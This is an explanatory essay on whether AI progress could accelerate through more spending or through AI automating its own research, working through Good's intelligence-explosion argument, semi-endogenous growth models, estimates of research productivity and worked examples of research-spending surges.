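# Input-driven and returns-driven acceleration in arguments about an AI intelligence explosion

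## What would make AI progress speed up, and why does the cause matter?

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) can speed up because people put more money, chips and staff into research. It can also speed up because AI systems do part of the research themselves and get better at it as they improve. Researchers disagree about how much each cause contributes. They also disagree about whether AI-driven research could keep speeding itself up until progress became far faster than it has ever been, which most of them call an intelligence explosion.

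Suppose two AI labs each found ways last year to halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality. This year each lab halved it twice, so the pace of progress at both has doubled. The first, the spending lab, sped up by multiplying its research budget. The second, the automated lab, kept its budget flat, but its AI systems now write the code, plan the experiments and read the results, and each generation of them does this better than the last.

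Progress at both labs would follow the same curve on a chart of the two years, but the forecasts differ. The spending lab can keep up its pace only while its budget keeps growing fast, because discoveries tend to get harder to make as the easy ones run out (economists have a standard growth model for this). Its budget can't grow that fast forever, and when budget growth slows, progress will slow too. The automated lab doesn't need a larger budget. Its pace will keep rising if each generation of AI adds more to research than the growing difficulty takes away, but will slow if it adds less. Knowing that a lab uses AI in its research is therefore not enough to predict that its progress will keep speeding up.

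Some invented figures make the point. They give each laboratory's efficiency, starting from 1.

| End of year | Steady pace | Pace rises, then falls back | Pace keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 | 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 48 | 1,024 |

The table shows levels of efficiency. A growth rate is the proportion by which a level rises in a year. Under the steady pace, the growth rate is constant because efficiency doubles every year, even though the step from 8 to 16 is larger than the step from 1 to 2. Acceleration here means that the growth rate itself rises. On the path where the pace keeps rising, efficiency doubles in the first year, quadruples in the second, and grows eightfold in the third and sixteenfold in the fourth. The path where the pace later fades is identical through the end of year 2, but two years later the two paths differ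 by a factor of about 21.

If growth rates are measured in natural logarithms, doubling in a year is a rate of ln 2, about 0.69, and quadrupling is a rate of ln 4, about 1.39, which is exactly twice as much. The two laboratories doubled their pace in this sense.

*Input-driven acceleration* is faster progress that comes from faster growth of money, chips and people, while research productivity follows its previous trend. *Returns-driven acceleration* is faster progress that comes from AI raising research effort enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of discovery. Both terms refer to causes, whereas *self-sustaining acceleration* refers to a pattern one could in principle test for: the growth rate of AI progress keeps rising although human labour and computing power stay fixed. If a lab's progress sped up only because of higher spending, it would slow once staff and chips were held fixed.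 At a lab where AI automates the research, the pace would keep rising under the same limits, provided the feedback was strong enough. Economists had a similar argument about whole countries when Krugman (1994), in *The Myth of Asia's Miracle*, attributed Singapore's boom to a one-time mobilisation of workers, schooling and capital and concluded that "input-driven growth is inevitably limited". Replies included *Notes on Krugman's Article on Myth of Asian Miracle* (1998).

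Real companies will show a mixture of the two, since better AI earns revenue and revenue buys chips. But what to watch depends on the cause. If the acceleration is input-driven, the useful signs are power supplies, capital markets and hiring. If it is returns-driven, the useful sign is how much research each new model adds. A funding squeeze might not end returns-driven acceleration. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that a self-sustaining acceleration of this kind could compress generations of progress into short periods and leave less time to put safeguards in place.

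### What goes into AI progress

A model's capabilities depend on training compute, algorithmic efficiency and data. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train the model. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when the compute needed halves. Data is the text, examples and practice problems the model learns from.

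Cunningham and colleagues illustrate rising efficiency with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match its ability to predict text by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 times a year. Efficiency multiplied by training compute gives *effective compute*, so a laboratory that triples its efficiency and quadruples its training compute has twelve times as much effective compute.

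*Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper from the AI trends research institute Epoch AI, found that growth in compute had contributed more to progress over the previous decade than better algorithms had. Algorithms still improved quickly. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months, according to a report on the same research by CSAIL, MIT's computer science laboratory.

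Gains from better algorithms and gains from more compute are harder to separate than multiplying them together suggests. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started from the estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed key innovations one at a time from small models and measured how much efficiency was lost. Even with an allowance for innovations they had not tested, they could account for a gain of less than 100 times at small scale. Much of the rest depends on scale, because some algorithms improve efficiency mainly when a developer has a lot of compute to run them on. Part of the apparent algorithmic progress may therefore come from larger compute budgets, which matters for any forecast in which algorithms keep improving after budgets stop growing.

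Data also complicates the picture. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that much of developers' apparent algorithmic progress comes from better training data. As a rough sign of the effort involved, he notes that the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly, as far as he could tell, from large AI laboratories. That is well below what those laboratories spend on compute, but still substantial.

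The inputs to AI research are easy to confuse with the ingredients of a model. To find better algorithms, a laboratory needs researchers, computing power to test their ideas (*experimental compute*), and increasingly AI systems that do research work, which also need computing power to run. Together these are called *research input*. Experiments can use far more compute than training the final model does. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs.

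Most arguments about an intelligence explosion focus on algorithmic efficiency, because a laboratory can in principle raise it without buying more chips. Better algorithms produce better AI, which then looks for further improvements to the algorithms. Anson Ho writes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that some debates depend enormously on this kind of software progress, including the one over whether automated research would make progress accelerate.

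Economists measure the strength of such a loop using *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another, with everything else held constant. If a laboratory hires 1 per cent more researchers and makes discoveries 0.5 per cent faster, the elasticity of discovery to researchers is 0.5. An elasticity this low could easily occur if the new researchers partly duplicate each other's work. If it stays at 0.5, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of staff, so doubling the staff raises the rate by only 41 per cent, and doubling the rate takes four times the staff. With an elasticity of 1, doubling the staff would double the rate. Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration depends on several such elasticities, one for each link in the loop.

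### Good's argument and its missing premise

The British statistician Irving John Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, before almost all of today's AI technology existed. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

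Good's conclusion that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion does not follow. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine designs a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself, the successor manages an improvement of 5 per cent, the next machine 2.5 per cent, and so on, halving each time. Every machine designs a better one, as Good requires, but none is more than about 21 per cent more capable than the first.

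If every machine achieves the full 10 per cent improvement and each round of design takes a year, capability grows by 10 per cent a year indefinitely. This adds up to a large gain, but the growth rate does not accelerate. If every machine also works twice as fast as its predecessor, the rounds take twelve months, six months, three months and so on. Infinitely many rounds then fit into two years, and capability passes every finite bound before the two years are over.

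Good's premise is true in all of these cases. He also needed a premise about returns, meaning how large an improvement each improved machine can make, and how quickly. His one guess on the subject, given without a derivation, was that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, it was "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated such a premise, the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. That thesis alone yields the steady 10 per cent a year, so for progress to speed up, something must also shorten the rounds or enlarge the steps.

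In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute posed the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" as a research question. An AI can use its mental labour to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which then yield more mental labour. Yudkowsky asked how much more mental labour the AI gets back than it puts in.

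Yudkowsky illustrated the question with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces by causing fission. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down. The doubling was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons emerges after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give the same *k*, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The time each round takes can therefore matter as much as the gain per round. Yudkowsky added that he was not arguing by analogy, since uranium is not intelligent and an AI might actively work around whatever limits it.

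He then described what each side would have to believe. In an "intelligence fizzle", good ideas run out so fast that an AI needs exponentially more work for each equal step in performance. For example, if the yield is the natural logarithm of the work put in, 1,000 units of work yield about 6.908 units, and reinvesting those raises the yield only to about 6.915. In an "intelligence combustion", machines join a world economy that has long grown roughly exponentially by reinvesting its output, and growth speeds up gradually as they take on more of the work. In an "intelligence explosion", an AI reinvests its gains in its own brain, which no human inventor could do.

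Yudkowsky defends a version of the intelligence explosion hypothesis. One of his arguments is that large gains in intelligence need not become exponentially harder, because human evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken for the step before. He calls this argument incredibly oversimplified. The evidence also comes from natural selection, and it isn't obvious that the difficulty grows in the same way for engineers.

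Another limitation of the pile as an illustration is that it doesn't show self-sustaining acceleration, which requires the growth rate itself to rise. With a constant *k* above 1, neutrons double at fixed intervals, so their growth rate stays the same. An AI that passed Yudkowsky's threshold could likewise improve itself indefinitely without its growth rate ever rising.

### Four meanings of "recursive self-improvement"

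People now usually call Good's idea *recursive self-improvement*, a term Yudkowsky popularised, but they define it differently. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects definitions of this and related terms from Good onwards. The definitions differ so much that two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

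In its loosest usage, "recursive self-improvement" means any feedback from AI to AI development. This already happens when programmers use a model to write code for the next one. A note by two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lists Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk among those who use the term this way. But almost every technology fits this definition, since people have long used machine tools to make better machine tools. A company could truthfully report recursive self-improvement in this sense while its progress was slowing.

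Others use the term to mean the full automation of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reserves it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet". Cunningham and colleagues call research *automatable* once AI can make improvements at least as good as human researchers' at the same cost, though they note that a laboratory might still employ people at that point.

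A third meaning is self-sustaining acceleration, which neither requires complete automation nor necessarily follows from it. A laboratory staffed entirely by machines will slow down if discoveries get harder faster than the machines get better, while one with a fixed human staff could accelerate on its own if AI multiplied the staff's output strongly enough. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term and ask only whether the feedback is strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

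The most extreme meaning is growth to infinity in finite time. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, whose terms Cunningham records, distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date, as it would be if the table's sequence of 2, 8, 64, 1,024 continued. In Type II, output becomes infinite by a definite date, as capability does when each round of design takes half as long as the one before. No physical quantity can become infinite, so if a model gives a Type II result, some limit outside its equations must take over before that date. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for Type II. Most other writers use it more loosely, for very fast and accelerating progress that AI drives by improving AI, which could transform the world even if output stayed finite.

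## Why does steady progress need ever more research?

*Semi-endogenous growth* is the standard growth model in which discoveries get harder to make, and most forecasts of an intelligence explosion that rely on a growth model use this one. Economists have argued since the 1990s over whether it or a rival model better explains the growth of whole countries.

### One equation

The economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed the model for national economies. The notation below follows Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, with a constant *c* added to set the units:

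$$g_A = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

The left-hand side is the growth rate of A. For AI, A is algorithmic efficiency and R is research input. In Jones's papers, A is the stock of ideas and R is the number of researchers. Economists usually measure the stock of ideas by total factor productivity, the part of a country's output that its labour and capital don't account for.

Lambda (λ) is the elasticity of new discoveries to current research input. It is below 1 if researchers partly duplicate each other's work.

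Beta (β) measures how fast discoveries get harder as A rises. If beta is 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate the same researchers can achieve. If it is 0, the difficulty never changes.

"Harder" refers to percentage gains. Suppose a team raises the number of transistors on a chip from 1,000 to 1,100 in one year. Many years later, the same effort raises it from 10,000 to 10,500 in a year. The later gain is five times as many transistors, but the growth rate has fallen from 10 to 5 per cent. When beta is between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries make the next absolute step easier but the next percentage step harder. When beta is above 1, they make both harder.

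With a fixed research staff, beta determines how much longer each doubling of efficiency takes than the one before. If lambda and beta are both 1 and efficiency rises from 1 to 2 in the first year, it keeps rising by 1 each year. The first doubling then takes one year, the second takes two and the third takes four. In general, each doubling takes 2 to the power beta times as long as the previous one. That is 15 per cent longer if beta is 0.2 and eight times as long if beta is 3.

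### The steady state

On a balanced growth path, A and R each grow at a constant rate. The growth rate of A can stay constant only if the right-hand side of the equation does, so R to the power lambda has to rise exactly as fast as A to the power beta. In log units, R to the power lambda grows at λ times the growth rate of R, and A to the power beta at β times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives

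$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_R = r\,g_R$$

The ratio *r* is the returns to research. If *r* is 0.5 and research input grows by 20 per cent a year, efficiency grows by 10 per cent a year. Faster growth doesn't last, because difficulty then rises faster than research input and slows it.

The long-run rate of progress depends on the growth of R, not its size. A laboratory with 10,000 researchers and one with 100 will progress at the same long-run rate if both expand their staff by 7 per cent a year and have the same lambda and beta. The larger laboratory will have a higher level of efficiency because of its size. Along the balanced path, A is proportional to R to the power r, so if r is 0.5, a one-time, permanent doubling of research input eventually makes a laboratory about 41 per cent more efficient than it would otherwise have been. Its growth rate rises for a while and then returns to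 its earlier value.

In a country, R can't outgrow the population forever, since at most everybody can become a researcher. Growth is called "semi-endogenous" because researchers inside the economy produce it, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which economists usually take as given. If r is one third and the labour force grows by 1 per cent a year, as Jones assumes, living standards in the United States would eventually grow by about 0.3 per cent a year, compared with roughly 2 per cent in the past.

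### The test that sank the first models

Earlier models had no such ceiling. Paul Romer, Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, and Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published three of them between 1990 and 1992. All three explained growth through profit-seeking innovators and in effect set beta to 0. This makes productivity growth proportional to the number of researchers, so in these models a country that permanently doubles its research staff also permanently doubles its growth rate. Economists call such models *fully endogenous*.

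In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, Jones (1995) compared this implication with the post-war record. The United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1950, and almost a million by the late 1980s. Japan went from about 120,000 in 1965 to more than 400,000 in 1987. If the implication held, American productivity growth should have risen about fivefold. Jones found no clear trend in productivity growth in the United States or Germany, and a decline in France and Japan. Regressions of productivity growth on research staff gave a long-run effect of zero or less.

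Ideas cross borders, so a single country may be the wrong unit for the test. But the number of research staff rose steeply in all four countries, so any weighted sum of the four would have risen steeply too.

The fully endogenous models could be right only if something else had held productivity back, by an exponentially growing amount, for decades. The economist Philip Trammell lists two suggestions in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*. Elias Dinopoulos and Constantinos Syropoulos explored whether rent-seeking, meaning effort spent on capturing existing wealth, grows along with research and cancels its effect. The technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison has blamed red tape and perhaps a change in research culture. Either might explain part of the record, but neither explains why the effect of growing research would have been offset almost exactly.

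### Chips, crops and drugs

National figures can't show whether improvements became harder to find or researchers spread their work over more products. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) therefore looked at individual products. For most of them, they calculated research productivity as the yearly growth rate of some measure of performance divided by the effective number of researchers (research spending divided by the wage of highly skilled workers). If discoveries were not getting harder, research productivity should have stayed level.

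Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That pace, about 35 per cent a year, held for decades from 1971, but maintaining it eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The team estimated the number of researchers from the research budgets of more than 35 companies. For conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba, they scaled down the budgets according to the share of the company's patents that concerned semiconductors.

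For farming, they compared the yields of four American crops with public and private research spending on each. Yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, but research productivity for corn fell by 5 to 9 per cent a year, depending on the version of the calculation. For medicines, they counted the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved. The yearly number showed very little trend from 1970 on, while research effort grew ninefold. Research productivity fell by a factor of 11 by 2007, then partly recovered to a fifth of its original level in 2014. The team conceded that a count of drugs does not measure how important each drug is.

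The table gives some of their estimates. The last column is 1 divided by beta, which equals r if lambda is 1. A smaller lambda would lower beta in proportion and leave r unchanged.

| Field | Change in research productivity per year | Beta | Returns to research (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| US agriculture, 1970–2007 | −2.7% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| US economy, 1930–2015 | −4.1% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
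| Wheat, 1969–2009 | −2.3% to −5.1% | 2.6 to 5.7 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | −5.2% to −8.9% | 3.8 to 6.4 | 0.2 to 0.3 |

The estimates come from a robustness check in Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, and graduate wages would then understate the cost of a researcher of constant quality. The team therefore assumed that this cost had grown by an extra 1 per cent a year. Research productivity still fell under that assumption, and also when the team used GDP per person in place of wages. The exception in both versions was one of two calculations for cotton, in which research productivity rose by more than 2 per cent a year.

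Chips have the lowest beta in the table, even though research effort on them rose 18-fold. Transistor density doubled about 20 times over the period while research effort doubled about four times, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of density. Corn needed a large increase in research for roughly one doubling of yields. A fall in research productivity is therefore poor evidence of low returns unless we know how much the technology improved over the same period. The same caution applies to AI, where efficiency has improved greatly in a few years and estimates of r for AI software differ considerably.

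Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues divide each year's growth by the same year's researchers. Research adds to a stock of knowledge that contributes to growth over many years but also loses value, so a year's growth depends heavily on earlier research. Bloom and colleagues did lag research by five years when they measured semiconductor productivity, but farm research in particular may need a much longer lag. Using the wrong lag could distort the size of beta in any field, but it seems less likely to account for a fall in research productivity as large and long as the one in chips.

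A newer paper, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), argues that firms still find ideas as readily as before but have more trouble turning them into growth. It follows the patents of all US firms over 45 years and finds that the average number of patents per unit of research input has increased, while the elasticity of patents to research input has stayed flat or risen.

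Patents are an awkward measure, however. Jones points out that most firms don't patent, and that a patent from 1980 may be very different from one granted in 2020 because law and policy have changed. And A in the equation stands for productivity, so beta is above 0 on either account. For AI, the finding is a reason to measure efficiency gains directly rather than count papers or new techniques.

### If researchers spread over more products

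Jones's 1995 result can also be explained without assuming that discoveries get harder. Young (1998), in *Growth Without Scale Effects*, and several later economists argued that a larger economy develops more kinds of product and divides its researchers among them. Suppose a country has 1,000 researchers and ten products. If its population doubles, it has 2,000 researchers and twenty products, still with 100 researchers on each. Each product improves at the same rate as before, so productivity grows no faster even though the number of researchers has doubled.

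Trammell calls these models *second-wave* endogenous growth. Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, show that all the rival theories are special cases of a single equation. In the notation used above, with Q for the number of product lines, it is

$$g_A = c\left(\frac{R}{Q}\right)^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

| Model | Assumptions | What steady growth takes | Effect of a permanently larger share of people in research |
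|---|---|---|---|
| First fully endogenous models | β = 0, Q constant | A constant number of researchers | Permanently faster growth |
| Semi-endogenous | β > 0, Q constant | A growing number of researchers | Faster growth for a time, then a higher level |
| Second-wave | β = 0, Q grows with population | A constant share of people in research | Permanently faster growth |

Ha and Howitt tested the semi-endogenous and second-wave models against American data and found that the data favoured the second-wave models. The growth rate of research staff had fallen more than threefold since 1953, but productivity growth had not dropped dramatically. Research spending had stayed between 2.1 and 2.9 per cent of GDP every year from 1957 to 2000, as steady growth requires in a second-wave model. Statistical tests found a common long-run trend between research spending and GDP, as the second-wave models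 imply, but none between research input and productivity. The semi-endogenous model also repeatedly forecast a slowdown that did not happen.

As of 2006, a slowdown could simply have been late, because an economy with semi-endogenous growth can take decades to settle on its new path. US productivity growth has been lower since about 2003, as Jones notes. Growth in US research employment also slowed, from 3.4 per cent a year before 2003 to 2.1 per cent after. This weakens Ha and Howitt's forecasting argument considerably, but one slowdown, which may have several causes, can't establish the semi-endogenous model.

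Bloom and colleagues' product studies looked like a more direct refutation. If spreading alone explained the decline in progress per researcher, a constant number of researchers on one product should keep improving it at a constant rate, and for chips and corn they didn't. Trammell thinks rising difficulty explains most of that decline, but he argues that the studies didn't settle the matter. He cites a 2025 reply in which Aghion and colleagues argue that when a product becomes too hard to improve, entrepreneurs may replace it with a new one that has room for improvement. Each product line would then show a beta above 0 while the whole economy behaved as if beta were 0.

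The dispute is therefore unresolved for whole economies. Algorithmic efficiency is closer to a single product line, and Aghion and colleagues concede in their reply that improvement within a single line gets harder. That makes the semi-endogenous equation a reasonable starting point for AI, unless researchers can keep moving to new approaches that still offer easy gains.

Trammell has also found an odd implication in nearly all second-wave models. If fewer products mean more researchers on each, a country could speed up its growth by abandoning products. The loss of variety wouldn't matter much, because the models already allow large quantities of old goods to make up for a lack of new ones. Taken literally, the models imply that a country that shrank its range of products fast enough could produce infinite output in as short a time as it liked. No country or firm seems to have tried anything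 like this, and the economists he asked hadn't noticed the problem. Young's original model avoids it because extra researchers on the same product add very little in that model.

The three kinds of model also differ on what happens once machines do the research. With beta at 0 and a fixed range of products, as in the first models, progress speeds up as soon as better AI means more research input, since nothing offsets the extra input. In a semi-endogenous model, automation removes the limit that population sets on R, but machine research still has to grow faster than the difficulty of research. Jones cautions that computers, laboratory instruments and the internet have automated parts of research for about a century and American growth hasn't risen, though it might have fallen without them.

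Trammell sees two possibilities for second-wave models. In one, there is a maximum rate at which anyone can improve a given product, however many researchers work on it. He finds it plausible that no team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. Full automation would still make the economy's growth rate rise without limit, because robots would build more robots ever more efficiently, but the rise might be fairly slow.

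The alternative, which he considers much less plausible, is that people have wasted most of their research effort on needless variety. If so, automated researchers who coordinated on a few products could produce extremely fast growth, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than the human researchers of several generations ago.

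## What happens to progress during and after a surge in research spending?

On a balanced growth path, efficiency grows at r times the growth rate of research input. But an economy or a laboratory reaches that path only after its research input has grown at a constant rate for a long time. AI laboratories have expanded in bursts, and a very fast expansion can't last. The effect of a burst on progress depends on how efficiency growth moves from one steady state to the next, which economists call *transitional dynamics*.

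### The transition equation

Jones's equation, $g_A = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$, gives the growth rate of efficiency at any moment. To find out how the growth rate itself changes, take logarithms of both sides:

$$\ln g_A = \ln c + \lambda \ln R - \beta \ln A$$

Then differentiate with respect to time. A logarithm changes at the proportional growth rate of the thing inside it, so ln R changes at the rate $g_R$ and ln A at the rate $g_A$. The constant drops out, which leaves

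$$\frac{\dot g_A}{g_A} = \lambda\, g_R - \beta\, g_A$$

The left-hand side is the proportional change per year in the growth rate of efficiency. Growth in research input raises it by $\lambda g_R$, and the growing difficulty of discovery lowers it by $\beta g_A$. Difficulty rises with efficiency, so the second effect is larger when progress is faster. The two effects cancel when $g_A = r\,g_R$, which is the steady state again.

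Multiplying both sides by $g_A$ gives

$$\dot g_A = \beta\, g_A\,(r\,g_R - g_A)$$

This is the logistic equation, which biologists use for a population that grows towards the largest size its habitat can feed. If $g_R$ stays constant and efficiency starts out growing at the rate $g_0$, the solution is

$$\frac{1}{g_A(t)} = \frac{1}{r\,g_R} + \left(\frac{1}{g_0} - \frac{1}{r\,g_R}\right)e^{-\lambda g_R t}$$

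The quantity $1/g_A$ is the number of years efficiency would take to multiply by about 2.72 at its current growth rate. The gap between $1/g_A$ and its long-run value shrinks at the rate $λg_R$, where $g_R$ is the growth rate of research input. Together with $g_R$, $r$ determines the long-run growth rate of efficiency and $λ$ determines how quickly efficiency growth approaches that rate.

There is also a more intuitive explanation of why growth responds with a delay. In an appendix to his 2021 paper, Jones solves the model for the level of A and finds that A to the power beta rises linearly with cumulative effective research, the sum of R to the power lambda over all past years. The growth rate is therefore roughly proportional to the ratio of this year's effective research to that total. When research input starts to grow faster, the ratio rises, but it takes some years to rise far. When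 input growth slows again, this year's research is still very large relative to a total that comes mostly from years with less research, so progress stays fast until the total catches up.

### A five-year surge

Suppose lambda and beta are both 0.5, so r is 1. Research input has long grown at 0.4 a year (about 1.5-fold), and efficiency has grown at the same rate. Then spending surges for five years, and research input grows at 1.1 a year, tripling every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, so this rate isn't outlandish. After the surge, research input grows at only 0.2 a year, half its rate before the surge.

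The growth rate after one year of the surge can be calculated from its reciprocal, $1/g_A$, which starts at 2.5 and has a long-run value under the surge of 1/1.1, or 0.91. The gap of 1.59 shrinks at a continuous rate of 0.55 a year, so 58 per cent of it, or 0.92, remains after one year. The reciprocal is then 0.91 + 0.92 = 1.83, which gives a growth rate of 1/1.83, or 0.55.

| Time | Growth of research input | Growth of efficiency | Yearly multiple of efficiency at that pace |
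|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| 1 year into the surge | 1.10 | 0.55 | 1.7 |
| 2 years | 1.10 | 0.70 | 2.0 |
| 3 years | 1.10 | 0.82 | 2.3 |
| 4 years | 1.10 | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| 5 years, end of the surge | 1.10 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| 1 year after the surge | 0.20 | 0.72 | 2.1 |
| 2 years after | 0.20 | 0.58 | 1.8 |
| 5 years after | 0.20 | 0.39 | 1.5 |
| 10 years after | 0.20 | 0.28 | 1.3 |
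| Long run | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.2 |

Research input growth rises to 1.1 at the start and stays there, while efficiency growth keeps rising for all five years. Efficiency growth doesn't seem to level off at first, because it gains about 0.15 in each of the first two years. Even with no feedback from AI to research, as in this example, the standard model predicts accelerating progress alongside steady input growth for several years after a jump in spending growth. An observer in year 4 who knew that input growth hadn't risen since year 0 might well conclude, wrongly, that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

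When the surge ends, progress slows immediately, by more than a quarter in the first year, but the rest of the decline takes much longer. Five years after the surge, efficiency is growing about as fast as it did before the surge, although research input is growing only half as fast as it did then. Ten years after the surge, efficiency is still growing 40 per cent faster than its new long-run rate.

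The delay is even clearer in the levels. Research input grows 245-fold during the surge, while efficiency improves 40-fold. Over the next ten years, research input grows only about 7-fold, while efficiency improves another 90-fold. Dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research input to estimate r would give 0.5 one year into the surge and 3.6 one year after it, although the true value is 1 throughout.

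The length of the delay depends on the individual values of lambda and beta, not just their ratio. The next table shows the same surge for three pairs of values that all make r equal to 1.

| Lambda and beta | Growth of efficiency at the end of the surge | 1 year after | 5 years after | 10 years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Both 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
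| Both 1 | 1.09 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

When beta is low, progress hardly reacts to the surge or to its end, and ten years after the surge ends, progress is still faster than it was before the surge. This could matter for AI if its beta is anywhere near the 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues estimated for computer chips, because a cut in spending growth might then take a decade or more to have its full effect on progress.

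The example makes two simplifying assumptions. It keeps lambda at 0.5 however fast the laboratory expands, but a laboratory that triples its research input every year probably loses a larger share of it to duplicated work and training newcomers, so the true rise could be smaller. It also assumes that research improves the models immediately. If new methods take a year or two to reach the models, both the rise and the fall come later than the table shows.

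### If research input stays flat, shrinks or jumps once

If research input stops growing altogether, the push disappears from the transition equation and only the drag remains:

$$\dot g_A = -\beta\, g_A^2$$

While research input is constant, $1/g_A$ rises by β every year. The growth rate halves after $1/(βg_A)$ years, and each later halving takes twice as long as the one before. If the laboratory in the example froze its research input at the end of the surge, the growth rate would halve from 0.99 after 2 years, halve again after another 4, and again after another 8. Efficiency would still rise 35-fold in the first ten years of the freeze, because the frozen level of research input is so much higher than any level before the surge.

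Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern "fizzling out". It occurs whenever beta is above 0, as it is in Bloom and colleagues' estimates for chips, wheat and corn. With research input fixed, growth would speed up only if beta were below 0, meaning that each discovery made the next percentage gain easier.

Research input can also shrink, for instance if investors lose patience. Jones worked out this case for countries whose populations are falling. If R declines at a constant rate η, the total amount of research that anyone will ever do is finite, so A approaches a ceiling:

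$$A_{\max} = A_0\left(1 + \frac{\beta\, g_0}{\lambda\,\eta}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the laboratory's research input falls at a rate of 0.1 a year after the surge, efficiency can improve by a factor of at most 119, no matter how much time passes. Jones calls the national version of this result the "Empty Planet", in which living standards stagnate while the population vanishes. He shows that when research declines steadily, the stock of ideas has a ceiling even if beta is 0, as in the fully endogenous models, where discoveries never get harder.

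A single large increase in research input, unlike a change in its growth rate, speeds up progress only temporarily. Suppose research input has been growing at 0.4 a year, rises tenfold overnight and then resumes growing at 0.4 a year. With lambda at 0.5, the growth rate of efficiency jumps by a factor of 10 to the power 0.5, about 3.2, from 0.40 to 1.26. It immediately starts to fall back towards the long-run rate, which hasn't changed.

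| Years after the tenfold increase | Growth of efficiency | Efficiency compared with no increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.26 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.9 times |
| 2 | 0.74 | 2.9 times |
| 5 | 0.53 | 5.6 times |
| 10 | 0.44 | 8.2 times |
| Long run | 0.40 | 10 times |

The pace returns to normal, but efficiency stays permanently higher by a factor of 10^r. If r were 0.5 instead of 1, the gain would be about 3.2-fold. Economists call this a *level effect*. A *growth effect* is a permanent change in the growth rate, which in this model comes only from a permanent change in the growth of research input or a change in lambda or beta.

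A level effect can be very large, as a tenfold gain in efficiency would be. Level effects can also follow one another. If a laboratory increases its research spending tenfold every few years, each increase starts a new burst of growth before the last one has faded, and its progress might look steady and permanent from outside.

### American growth as a long surge

In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, Jones (2002) argues that the United States was in this position. American income per person had grown at about 1.8 per cent a year for 125 years, so steadily that most economists thought the country was close to a balanced growth path. On such a path, the share of people in research and the time people spend at school are constant. But between 1950 and 1993, the average schooling of American adults rose from about 8.5 years to 12.5, and the share of workers doing research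 in the five leading economies (the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and Britain) more than quadrupled.

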